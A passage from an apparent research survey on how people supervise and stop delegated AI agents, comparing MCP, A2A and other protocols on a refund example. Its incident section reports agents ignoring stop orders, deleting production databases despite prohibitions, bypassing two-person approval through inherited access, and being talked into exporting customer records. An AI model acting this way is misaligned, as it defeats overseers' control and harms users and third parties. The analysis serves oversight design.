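Reviews of finished code show a similar change over months, although the cause is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by agents. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same period.

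Yu and his co-authors interpret the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers inspected the code less closely. But careful reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults, and the team didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approvals, but it used the same collection of reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

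The other parts of the argument have weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues base the loss of skill on the interview study with developers, which Passi also co-authored, and on other work, including a study of people writing essays with AI. They present the effect on training as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

### Fewer requests and limits set in advance

Mitchell and her co-authors still want people to supervise agents, but want developers to treat the supervisor's attention as scarce. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before submitting it for review, and ordinary software could first check anything that needs no human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate supervisors between tasks and plant known errors to test whether supervisors still notice them. For the refund list, a program could compare all 400 entries with the payment records and show the clerk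 only the doubtful ones.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

Users may also give more thought to larger decisions. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. So users don't approve everything automatically. This doesn't prove that they are better at finding errors in plans, though, since they may reject a safe plan in favor of another approach.

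Auto mode, Anthropic's remedy, replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so also asking people as inattentive as these testers to approve every command would have raised the total only to 943. The experiment compared responses to dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones.

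Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These requests may get more attention because they are rarer, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Users can also decide before the work starts whether to allow some actions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, when another program runs Claude Code in manual mode, the agent can take an action that needs approval only if a rule or a program approves it. If nobody answers, the agent doesn't take the action, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

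Rules set in advance work only if they are narrow. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in effect allowed almost any command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the classifier can still check each command.

A limit is also more reliable if it doesn't depend on the agent to obey it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing an application's permitted behaviour into a specification that software outside the agents enforces. The specification can include checkpoints where work pauses until a person responds.

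Such a checkpoint could pause the refund agent after each batch, but it would not distinguish the 60 wrong entries from the 340 correct ones. A clerk would still have to find the errors before approving the next batch.

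## How much control the protocols provide, tested on one task

In the refund case, the shop has found its mistake after three batches and knows what it wants the refund agent to do. The protocol they share determines which instructions the shop can send as defined messages, which it has to improvise in ordinary language, and which it can't send at all.

### Questions for comparing controls

Controls over delegated work differ in five respects:

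- When the control acts. A cap on the size of each refund acts before the work, a hold acts during it, and a reversal acts afterwards.
- What it changes. This may be the goal, the limits on the work, its pace, the agent's authority, the choice of agent, or the effects of work already done.
- How far it reaches. It may affect only the first delegatee, or every agent that holds part of the task.
- Whether it asks or compels. A hold message asks the refund agent to wait, whereas a bank that rejects the agent's credential leaves it no choice.
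- How the delegator learns that it has worked. The delegator may get an acknowledgement of receipt, a report from the delegatee, or a record that the delegatee can't alter.

Feedback messages differ in what triggers them, how detailed they are and what evidence they include. The refund agent could report after each batch, once an hour or only when the shop asks. It could send the word "working", the number 150 or a list of customers. As evidence, it could give its own statement or the payment provider's transaction numbers, which the shop can look up.

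The stop messages in the contract net, FIPA, MCP and A2A are all sent during the work and request an end to all of it, but they can't force the recipient to stop. Only the contract net requires the message to be passed down the chain of delegatees, and only FIPA and A2A define a reply about the outcome.

None of the four protocols defines a message for other kinds of control, such as lowering the refund agent's spending limit during the task or handing its unfinished batches to another agent.

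### The refund case in four protocols

The refund agent has paid 130 correct refunds and 20 wrong ones. Of the 250 refunds still to be paid, 40 are wrong. The shop doesn't want to end the whole job, but ending it is the only change to running work that all four protocols define a message for.

The shop first wants to pause the work after batch three. In the contract net, it could do this by withholding permission to continue, provided the two sides had arranged such pauses in advance. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can offer something similar by asking a question before each batch, which the shop can leave unanswered. But a long pause may outlast the server's time limit for the task. In one of the protocol's examples this limit is one hour, so a shop that spent two hours checking its list might return to a failed task.

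FIPA has no message for a hold. The shop could send a separate request to pause, but the standard doesn't define how that request affects the first task. In A2A, the shop can write "hold after this batch" in a message to the running task. A cooperative agent could then change the task's state to *input required* and wait, which is close to a pause, but the shop can't require it to do so.

Next, the shop wants to remove the 40 wrong entries. A2A gives the shop the most freedom to do this while the task runs. A2A messages can carry structured data as well as text, so the shop could attach a machine-readable list of the entries. But A2A doesn't define what the list means, so the agent has to work out from the accompanying text whether to remove those customers or pay only them.

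If the shop can't send a correction, it has to cancel the task and send a new one for the 210 correct entries. This is risky if the shop doesn't know when the first task stopped. Suppose the refund agent completes batch four before the cancel takes effect, and the shop has already sent the new list. If the errors are spread evenly, that batch contains 42 correct entries and eight wrong ones, so 42 customers will be paid twice. Before sending the new list, the shop needs to know that payments have ended and whom the agent has paid, not just that the cancel arrived.

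In A2A, the new task can refer to the old one, and the agent should use the reference to understand the request. This may help a careful agent notice that the two tasks overlap, but A2A doesn't require the agent to check for duplicate payments.

All four protocols treat reversing the 20 wrong refunds as new work. None has a standard way to record that one task offsets part of another, apart from A2A's general reference between tasks.

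The customer notices are harder for the shop to control. Terminating a contract net task would also end its subcontract for notices, including those to customers whose refunds were correct. In the other protocols, the shop has no message that reaches the notice agent, though in A2A the shop can ask the refund agent in ordinary language to pass on a correction. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but CancelTask applies to a single task, so the shop couldn't use it to cancel a whole group, even if the group included the notices.

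Finally, the shop wants proof of what has happened. An A2A agent could attach an updated list of refunds to the task after every batch. If it hasn't, the shop may have little chance to get one after cancelling. Google Cloud tells clients of its A2A service to expect no more updates on a task after a supported cancellation. The service returns the task in its reply to the cancel request, so the list must already be attached. The body of the request must be empty, so the shop can't use it to ask for a list.

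In the table, "free text" means that the shop can send the instruction, but its effect depends on how the agent interprets it.

| What the shop wants | Contract net, 1980 | FIPA, 2002 | MCP Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the whole job (not needed here) | termination | *cancel* | tasks/cancel | CancelTask |
| Hold | withhold permission, if the parties arranged pauses | missing; a separate request is possible | leave a question unanswered, if the server asks one | free text |
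| Correct the list | information message, if the contractor has a procedure for it | missing; cancel and start again | answer to a question, if the server asks one | free text, with data attached |
| Continue with the correct entries | information message, after an arranged pause | new request | answer to a question, or a new tool call | free text, or a new task if the old one has ended |
| Reverse 20 refunds | new contract | new request | new tool call, if the server has a suitable tool | new task |
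| Recall or correct 20 notices | missing; termination would stop every unfinished notice | missing | missing | free text, for the refund agent to pass on |
| Show which refunds stand | interim and final reports, with free content | result at the end; earlier news by separate subscription | free text while working; a result only on completion | files or data attached to the task |

An MCP server could fill some of these gaps by offering a separate tool, such as *pause_refunds*. This would give the shop a precise command, but another company's tool might use a different name or finish the current batch before pausing. Each shop would need to learn each server's commands, which a common protocol is supposed to make unnecessary.

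### Why the gaps matter more with modern agents

These gaps were tolerable in a contract net search because its contractors did well-specified work that left no lasting effects outside the network, but many tasks for language-model agents don't meet both conditions.

Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If the refund agent has an independent 95% chance of handling each batch correctly, its chance of handling all eight correctly is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, apply the same reasoning to repeated runs of a task. They also warn against reading too much into measurements of the longest tasks agents can do. One widely used measure counts a task length as achieved when agents succeed half the time, which doesn't show that anyone can safely leave them unattended for that long.

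People also give agents vague instructions, and may discover what they should have specified only when they see the results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An owner who noticed this would probably want to set a minimum price without stopping sales. Results improved at Anthropic's offices in a second trial, which had better oversight tools and another agent acting as chief executive, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

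An agent's mistakes can affect people who never used it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an incident in which an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

Agents can also sub-delegate tasks to people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people. A study of 303 jobs on the site traced 99 to MCP or another automated channel. If an agent has hired someone to visit an address, a stop message to the agent ends the errand only if the agent can reach that person in time.

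Delegators also can't rely on reports of success because, as Zhu and Cai point out, neither MCP nor A2A establishes that a task marked "completed" has produced what the delegator wanted. A second agent checking the work may not help if it receives the same misleading information as the first. During the vending experiment, Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. An owner relying only on Claude's reports would have had a poor basis for deciding when to intervene.

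A stop message also depends on the recipient's compliance, which recent tests show a delegator cannot assume.

### Evidence from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong between people and agents, and how this changes when agents do more by themselves. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused a failure or harm in its interaction with people.

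Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than 16 rounds and ended with 12 types of failure. To check that others could apply the types consistently, the two independently classified 139 incidents. Their agreement scores for each type ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead. These are the types most relevant to control and feedback:

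| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
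| The error is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and this fails | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nobody can undo or put right what happened | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Authority granted for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 | 44 |

An incident could count under several types. The remaining four types were uncertainty about where information came from (224), uncertainty about the agent's role (88), gradual changes in its behaviour (56) and unhealthy dependence on it (54).

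Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and shutting the agent down. In the incidents they studied, people could easily hand over authority but had almost no way to limit it. A director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it, from her phone, to stop. It kept going and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. In another case, a company founder told a coding agent from Replit to make no changes, but it deleted the company's production database.

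In both cases, the user gave the order through the same channel as any other instruction. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition.

More message types would not have prevented every failure. A Cursor coding agent deleted another company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to send a hold. A credential without permission to delete databases would have helped. An approval step might have helped too, but only if it came before the deletion and the agent could not bypass it. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and avoided the two-person approval that production changes normally required.

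The counts don't show how common these failures are, because the databases contain only publicly reported incidents. Cases where someone pauses an agent in time are unlikely to be reported, so the counts also don't show how often users have a suitable control and use it successfully. The search also missed some relevant cases. In a random sample of 280 records it passed over, 23 met the criteria, which suggests it missed about 230 in total. All 23 fit the existing types of failure.

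Comparisons between the two levels of autonomy are also uncertain because most high-autonomy incidents are more recent and involve different products. Some low-autonomy cases have little to do with delegated tasks, such as a smart speaker that played loud music at 2 am. The researchers excluded failures entirely between agents. The incidents therefore support the claim that people lack intermediate controls, but whether a protocol between agents should provide them is a separate question.

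### The case for a small vocabulary

The designers of MCP and A2A had good reasons to keep their protocols small. Each company has to build, test and maintain support for every message type. If a protocol requires a hold message, a company whose booking system can't pause a job has to either reject the protocol or pretend to comply. A false confirmation would be worse than no hold message, because the delegator might rely on it. If the hold is optional, the delegator still has to plan for agents that don't support it.

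A small protocol can also spread quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A as standardising agent cards, tasks, messages and artifacts. In April 2026, a year after A2A's launch, the Linux Foundation reported that more than 150 organisations supported it, with production use in areas such as finance, insurance and supply chains. The Linux Foundation hosted A2A and had an interest in promoting it, and the figures don't show that A2A spread because it was small. But a more extensive protocol that few companies adopted would give most delegators no additional control.

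MCP's designers have removed task features as well as added them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision replaced three levels of checks for task support with a single flag and dropped the separate method for fetching results.

The second argument is that detailed controls could expose the workings that A2A lets agents keep private. To send "pause after step four" or "skip the second check", a client would need to know how the agent divides up the work. A vendor may regard that as a trade secret, and revealing it could also expose information about other customers. The vendor might also want to change its method later without breaking clients' controls.

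A fixed set of message types could never cover every correction that people might want to make. Language models let people write corrections in ordinary language, an option that wasn't available to Smith or FIPA. The shop can write, "Pause after this batch, remove the 40 attached entries, then continue with the rest without paying anyone twice." An agent that understands this can act on three of the shop's needs at once, without a standard message type for faulty refund lists. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, requirements added in ordinary language helped every model.

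Changing a task while it runs also makes it harder to connect its inputs to its outputs. If the shop changes its list twice, it may be hard to tell which version led to a particular refund. A2A forbids restarting finished tasks partly to keep this connection clear. Small tasks that the shop can cancel and replace would leave a clearer record, provided the replacement doesn't start too soon.

### When other software has to act on the message

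Free text works best when only the sender and the receiving agent need to understand the message. Companies put other software between or around their agents, and that software may also need to recognise control messages.

One example is a gateway, a program that passes messages between the shop and its agents. For requests sent over the web, the Model Context Protocol requires clients to put the task's identifier in a header, a label outside the body of the message. Another header contains the name of the method, such as tasks/cancel. These headers let a gateway send the request to the right server, but it could also use them to take a control action when a typed request arrives. For a cancel request, it could deliver the message ahead of others and block any payment requests for that task that pass through it. Those payments would stop even if the refund agent ignored the cancel request.

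The gateway would find it much harder to recognize "please stop" in the text of an A2A message. A search for the word "stop" would also match "Don't stop if one payment fails". A language model could interpret most such messages, but it would add delay and make some mistakes, and the gateway would have to read private content that it might otherwise not read.

Typed messages also make logs easier to audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know how long payments continued after the shop ordered the agent to stop. If the log contains a cancel message and the payment records have times, a program can calculate the delay. With free text, the auditor must first find the order among the other messages, and the shop and the agent's vendor may disagree about whether "let's wait on these" was an order.

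Permissions raise a similar problem. The shop may want to let its night clerk pause refunds but not add customers to the list. If these are separate message types, ordinary software can allow one and reject the other. If both are free text, the software can only allow or block all of the clerk's messages to the agent, unless it tries to interpret each one. The refund agent then has to enforce the distinction, and someone might talk it out of doing so. In one of Wang's incidents, someone persuaded a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration.

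Zhu and Cai make the same point about tools. When an agent calls a tool with a named operation and defined arguments, the receiving service can check who is calling, reject invalid arguments, record the request and return a structured reply. They add that a valid request may still be the wrong one. A typed hold can name the wrong task, and permitted payments can add up to an unacceptable total.

Defining a message type in a protocol doesn't make the recipient obey the message, as MCP's tasks/cancel shows. Some controls don't need a delegation message. For example, the shop can ask the bank to block the agent's credential without using MCP or A2A.

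The arguments for free text are strongest for the content of a correction, since no protocol needs a message type for "these 40 customers were charged correctly". They are weaker for instructions to hold, resume or stop, which are common to many kinds of work and which a gateway or permission system may need to recognise. They are also weaker for the agent's reply. If the agent sent a typed confirmation that payments had ended, with a list of those that went through, the shop's software could wait for it before sending the 210 correct entries to a new task. The agent could provide this without revealing how it works.

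The two approaches can work together. A hold or correction could have both a fixed label and an explanation in ordinary language. A gateway would use the label to identify the kind of instruction, and the agent would read the explanation.

Such labels could also be defined in an extension instead of the core protocol. A2A allows extensions that give the open fields in its messages a fixed format. An agent can require an extension, and must then return an error if the client hasn't declared support for it. A company that only answers simple questions could ignore an extension for holds, while one that handles payments could require it. The shop would benefit only if its refund agent's vendor had adopted the same extension.

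## Proposals of 2026: richer messages and enforceable limits

Several designs from 2026 address gaps like those in the refund case. Some add messages or fields so that delegators and delegatees can exchange more information about a task. Others limit what a delegatee can do, whether or not it reads or obeys its messages.

### Agreed evidence and closer monitoring

Tomašev and colleagues suggest several additions to MCP and A2A. They describe them as "merely illustrative examples" and did not test them.

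One proposal is a *verification policy*, a field in an A2A task that lists the evidence a delegatee must supply with its result. In one example, the delegatee must supply a signed log of software tests, which another agent checks, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. A delegatee that can't supply the evidence has to decline the task, so the delegator finds out before any work begins.

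At present, "completed" in A2A is only the delegatee's claim. With a verification policy, the shop could require the payment provider's transaction number for every refund. But the policy tests only for problems the delegator has foreseen. A proof that the refund agent had processed the list exactly as instructed would be valid even though 60 entries were wrong. Cryptographic proofs also take time and computing power, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that users with less money might not be able to afford them.

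Their second suggestion is a monitoring stream for MCP, in which the delegatee reports events as it works. The two sides would agree on one of four levels of detail:

- whether the delegatee is running
- updates to its high-level plan
- its written reasoning
- its full internal state

An MCP task now offers only a state and an optional line of text. If the shop received plan updates, it might learn that batch four was about to start. The more detailed levels could expose a vendor's trade secrets. The stream carries only feedback, so the shop would need another way to stop the batch.

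### Handing over unfinished work

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to save *checkpoints*, snapshots of unfinished work in a standard format. The A2A task would record where to find the latest checkpoint so that another agent could resume from it. A contract could name a backup agent that takes over if a checkpoint doesn't arrive on time. In the simulations by Noack and colleagues, nobody completed a task after its contractor was destroyed. A backup agent with access to checkpoints might have finished it.

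However, a checkpoint can be out of date. If the refund agent saves one only after each batch and crashes partway through the next, its backup could pay some customers twice. If the first agent is slow but has not crashed, both agents may pay the same people unless the shop withdraws the first agent's access to the bank before the backup starts.

The parties would also need a way to measure and pay for partial work. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, checkpoints may not suit every task.

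### Reports from further down the chain

The shop has no contact with the agent that sends its customer notices, and the refund agent may withhold which supplier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the agents it hires and send a signed summary up the chain. The refund agent might report that the notice agent has sent 130 notices and has 20 in its queue. At the end, it would also pass on the notice agent's signed statement.

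A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. The shop therefore has to trust that the refund agent is able to check its supplier, and a third party could certify that ability. As with Singh's delegated commitments, the refund agent would remain responsible to the shop, but it could make its own claim against the notice agent.

In a long chain, the person at the top can't realistically check every agent. The proposed remedy is a *liability firebreak*, a point where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask that person for new authority. This adds an approval step where responsibility would otherwise become unclear, but it delays the work whenever the agent asks.

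### AWCP: lending files for a limited time

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AWCP*, present a protocol for lending another agent a set of files. The delegatee works on the files with its own tools instead of receiving a description of them. The Agent Workspace Collaboration Protocol (AWCP) has five messages:

| Message | Sender | Phase | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVITE | delegator | negotiation | the task, the files and a proposed lease |
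| ACCEPT | delegatee | negotiation | where it will work, and any tighter limits it wants |
| START | delegator | provisioning | the exact expiry time and the means of reaching the files |
| DONE | delegatee | completion | a summary of the work |
| ERROR | either | any | a code, an explanation and an optional hint |

The execution phase runs between provisioning and completion. During it, the delegatee does the work and streams its progress and intermediate results. The lease sets how long the delegatee may use the files and whether it may change them or only read them. The delegatee can shorten the lease or restrict itself to reading, but the delegator always knows the final terms before the work starts.

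This gives the two sides a shared time limit, which contract net awards lacked. Early cancellation is less clear. The delegator's records have a *cancelled* state, but none of the five messages cancels a task, and the delegatee's records have no matching state. The accompanying software includes a cancellation command for the delegator. A programmer working from the five messages alone might use ERROR to cancel, but the delegatee could then mistake a change of plan for a fault.

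The delegator's control also depends on how it shares the files. Over a live connection, every change appears immediately in the delegator's folder, and the delegator can cut the connection. If the delegator sends a copy, it can hold back the delegatee's changes until it approves them, but the delegatee still has the copy after the lease ends.

Nie and colleagues tested the software with 161 small automated tests and demonstrated it on two jobs. In one, an agent that could process only text lent a folder of more than 100 images to an agent that could see them. The second agent sorted the images and removed damaged files. In the other job, an agent sent a contract to be stamped. The delegatee found that an identity document was missing and replied with ERROR, so the delegator had to start a new delegation that included the document. An A2A agent could have kept the task open and asked for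 the document. Neither demonstration involved a cancellation or an expired lease.

### LDP: contracts and reasons for failure

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds delegation contracts to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP). A contract travels with the task and states what the delegator expects. This is a shortened version of Prakash's example:

```
Objective:           summarise the quarterly report
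Success criteria:    at most 300 words; include revenue figures
Budget:              6,000 tokens and $0.05
Delegation depth:    2
Deadline:            18:00 UTC on 15 March 2026
If violated:         reject the result
```

The contract fills a gap, since neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for a task's budget. But it doesn't stop the delegatee from overspending, because the delegator's software checks the budget and deadline only when the result arrives. In one example, the delegatee uses 8,200 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), and the software rejects the result after the delegator has incurred the cost. The delegatee could also understate what it used. The success criteria are ordinary text that software can't reliably check, and nothing enforces the depth limit while the task runs.

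LDP also replaces free-text error messages with seven categories of failure:

| Category | Try again? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| runtime | yes | repeat the task or send it to another delegatee |
| transport | yes | repeat it after increasing delays |
| session | yes | reconnect |
| policy | no | refer the contract violation to someone with authority |
| capability | no | choose another delegatee |
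| quality | no | accept the result with a warning |
| identity | no | treat it as an authentication failure |

An LDP error can also include partial output. It is more useful to a delegator's software than FIPA's *failure*, whose reason could be empty. However, advice to try again is safe to follow only if the first attempt had no lasting effects, unlike a half-finished batch of refunds. WS-BusinessActivity handled this better, because two of its failure messages confirmed that none of the work remained in effect.

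Adding a contract increased the size of a task submission by 54%, from 972 to 1,497 bytes. Checking the result took 0.45 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the half a second or more that a language model needs to respond. Prakash did not test whether contracts or failure categories led to better results.

The paper's other experiments concern the choice of delegatee, which a delegator must make again whenever it replaces one mid-task. In a simulation with ten delegatees, three exaggerated their quality. Choosing the delegatee with the highest claimed quality produced an average score of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for a random choice and 0.95 for a choice based on verified quality. The simulation used the delegatees' true quality as the "verified" figures, so it doesn't show that anyone could obtain such figures in practice.

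Relying on claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many delegatees exaggerating a lot. Prakash also tested three versions of Claude on ten tasks. Choosing by their claims scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and choosing by verified quality both scored 9.30. This is weak evidence of a difference because there were so few tasks and one of the competing models acted as judge.

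### ScopeAct: an executor that can hand the task back

An agent that is stuck may keep working without reporting a failure. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) deals with this in a system that operates phone apps. A large model, the planner, divides a task into subgoals, each with a stopping condition such as "the saved expense is displayed". A faster, cheaper model, the executor, then chooses one action at a time from a list that ordinary software has prepared.

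Instead of an action, the executor can return DONE to signal that it has met the stopping condition, or BREAK to signal that it can't reliably continue. Before accepting DONE, the software runs checks, such as whether the executor has entered all the required text. It also interrupts the executor if the same screen keeps appearing, if progress stalls, or after 12 actions without a return to the planner. The planner then examines the screen and revises the plan. Once the executor has finished every subgoal, the planner checks the result against the original request.

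Zhang tested the system on 348 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks whether the phone ends up in the right state. Each version of the system had up to 30 minutes and 100 actions per task. Zhang also calculated how many tasks each version completed within the benchmark's own, much lower action limit.

| Version | Success with the longer limit | Success within the benchmark's limit |
|---|---|---|
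| Complete system | 96.3% | 81.0% |
| Task ends at the first interruption | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| No final review by the planner | 74.4% | 64.7% |
| No automatic interruptions | 95.1% | 77.3% |
| Large model chooses every action | 79.9% | 72.4% |

The best of ten rival systems scored 92.8% with the longer limit and 79.3% with the benchmark's own limit. ScopeAct also cost less, at about $0.10 per task compared with $0.40 to $0.86 for the six strongest rivals that used paid models.

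The planner's ability to repair a failed plan made the largest difference. With the longer limit, the automatic interruptions made a difference of only 1.2 percentage points, which was no larger than the typical variation between runs. Zhang removed all the interruption rules together, so the results don't show the effect of the 12-action limit by itself.

The software's interruptions may matter more with an executor that rarely sends BREAK, the message for giving up and asking for help. In the complete system, 296 of the 414 interruptions came from BREAK and 118 from the software. When Zhang used a smaller open model as the executor, it sent BREAK 0.02 times per task instead of 0.85, and the success rate with the longer limit fell to 89.9%.

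One developer designed both sides of ScopeAct, so the tests don't show how the signals would work between agents from different companies. The planner also can't correct the executor while it is acting. If a refund took three taps, the executor could issue four refunds before the software stopped it.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A better message still depends on the delegatee's response, but a control action, such as withdrawing a credential, doesn't.

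Suppose the bank accepts tokens that list the customers an agent may pay. After discovering its mistake, the shop could withdraw the refund agent's token and issue another that lists only the 210 remaining correct customers and allows one refund each. The bank would then reject the 40 wrong refunds and any second payment to customers in the first three batches, even if the agent never read the correction.

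Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens that carry conditions of this kind, such as permission only to read files in one folder. Each agent in a chain could add conditions before passing the token on. The refund agent could then give the notice agent access to customers' email addresses but not to their payments. This is another of their untested examples, although it relies on older cryptographic methods.

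Such a limit works only if the service that enforces it can interpret it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a user who allows an agent to send an approved summary to Alice. The system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail, so the mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent write to Bob. Similarly, a bank whose credentials permit refunds to anyone can't enforce the shop's list.

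Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, would check an agent's current authority each time it acts instead of relying on what a token said when someone issued it. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open a folder only if two conditions hold:

1. An unbroken chain of delegation leads to the agent from a person who may open the folder.
2. The agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs.

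The agent loses access if the hour runs out or somebody removes the session. Removing one link in a chain also removes the authority of every agent that depends on it.

Ibrahim and Li explain how to add a depth limit, *K*, on the number of times agents may pass authority on, though they leave it out of their core model. With *K* = 0, the refund agent would have to do everything itself. With *K* = 1, it could pass some of its authority to the notice agent, which could not pass it any further. The limit restricts only the passing of authority, so the notice agent could still send customers' names to a third agent unless another rule prevented it.

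The design requires a central service that all parties trust, and software that intercepts each action and consults that service. Ibrahim and Li support the design with mathematical proofs and speed tests on large synthetic sets of permissions. These can't show whether a company would set the right limits.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date takes effect without any message, so it works even if the delegator has crashed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines an expiry date with a cryptographic link between an agent's actions and a responsible person. It offers a proof that the time limit holds under stated assumptions, including that standard cryptography is secure.

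Choosing how long a credential should last is difficult. Suppose the refund agent needs ten minutes for each batch, and the shop cannot withdraw a credential early. If the shop finds its mistake just after issuing a one-hour credential, the agent can finish all five remaining batches and pay all 40 wrong refunds. With a ten-minute credential, it can finish only one more batch, with about eight wrong refunds. But the shop then has to renew the credential six times an hour, and if its system goes offline for ten minutes, the correct refunds stop too.

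### What revocation leaves in place

Tomašev and colleagues would let security software automatically revoke credentials along an entire chain if an agent behaved suspiciously. The revocation could reach the notice agent, but it might also interrupt work for someone else. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as it has authority from another, independent source.

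According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of revocation depends on how far an operation has progressed. For one refund, the possibilities are:

| Stage | Effect of revoking the agent's credential | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not ordered it | the bank rejects the order | nothing |
| The bank has the order but has not paid | none on this order | ask the bank to cancel it |
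| The connection failed and nobody knows whether the bank paid | the agent can't try again | ask the bank what happened |
| The customer has the money | none | try to recover it |
| The customer has read the notice | none | send a correction |

In the third case, the shop should count the money as spent until it knows what happened. Otherwise, it may ask another agent to pay the same refund.

Agents can each obey their own limit and together exceed the limit that the delegator intended. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item asks two other agents to help, and each has permission to buy one. Both buy one, so the user ends up with two items. To prevent this, a shared record must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, before either agent can buy.

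Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A service can recognise a repeated order that carries the same identifier, but a language-model agent may respond to a failed connection by trying something different. It might replace one refund of 50 with two of 25, which the bank would treat as new orders. A limit on the total paid to each customer would catch this.

Revocation also leaves the delegator's obligations to other people in place. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes in its method for testing agents the rule that withdrawing authority prevents new uses of it but does not erase a purchase or promise that someone has already accepted. Suppose the refund agent, with the shop's permission, has ordered printed letters for customers without email addresses. If the shop revokes its authority, the agent can't order more letters, but the shop still has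 to pay the printer or negotiate a cancellation. As with Singh's social commitments, the party owed something has a say in whether the obligation ends.

Their method therefore distinguishes a task that has ended from one that the parties have settled. A cancelled task may end with a bill unpaid or a dispute unresolved, but a task counts as fulfilled only when the parties have accepted evidence of the outcome and have met or properly transferred every obligation. A tester could revoke an agent's authority just after it placed an order, then check whether the system still recorded the debt. The method comes with software that checks some of its rules. However, its travel and factory examples are invented, and it has not yet been shown to find such failures in working systems.
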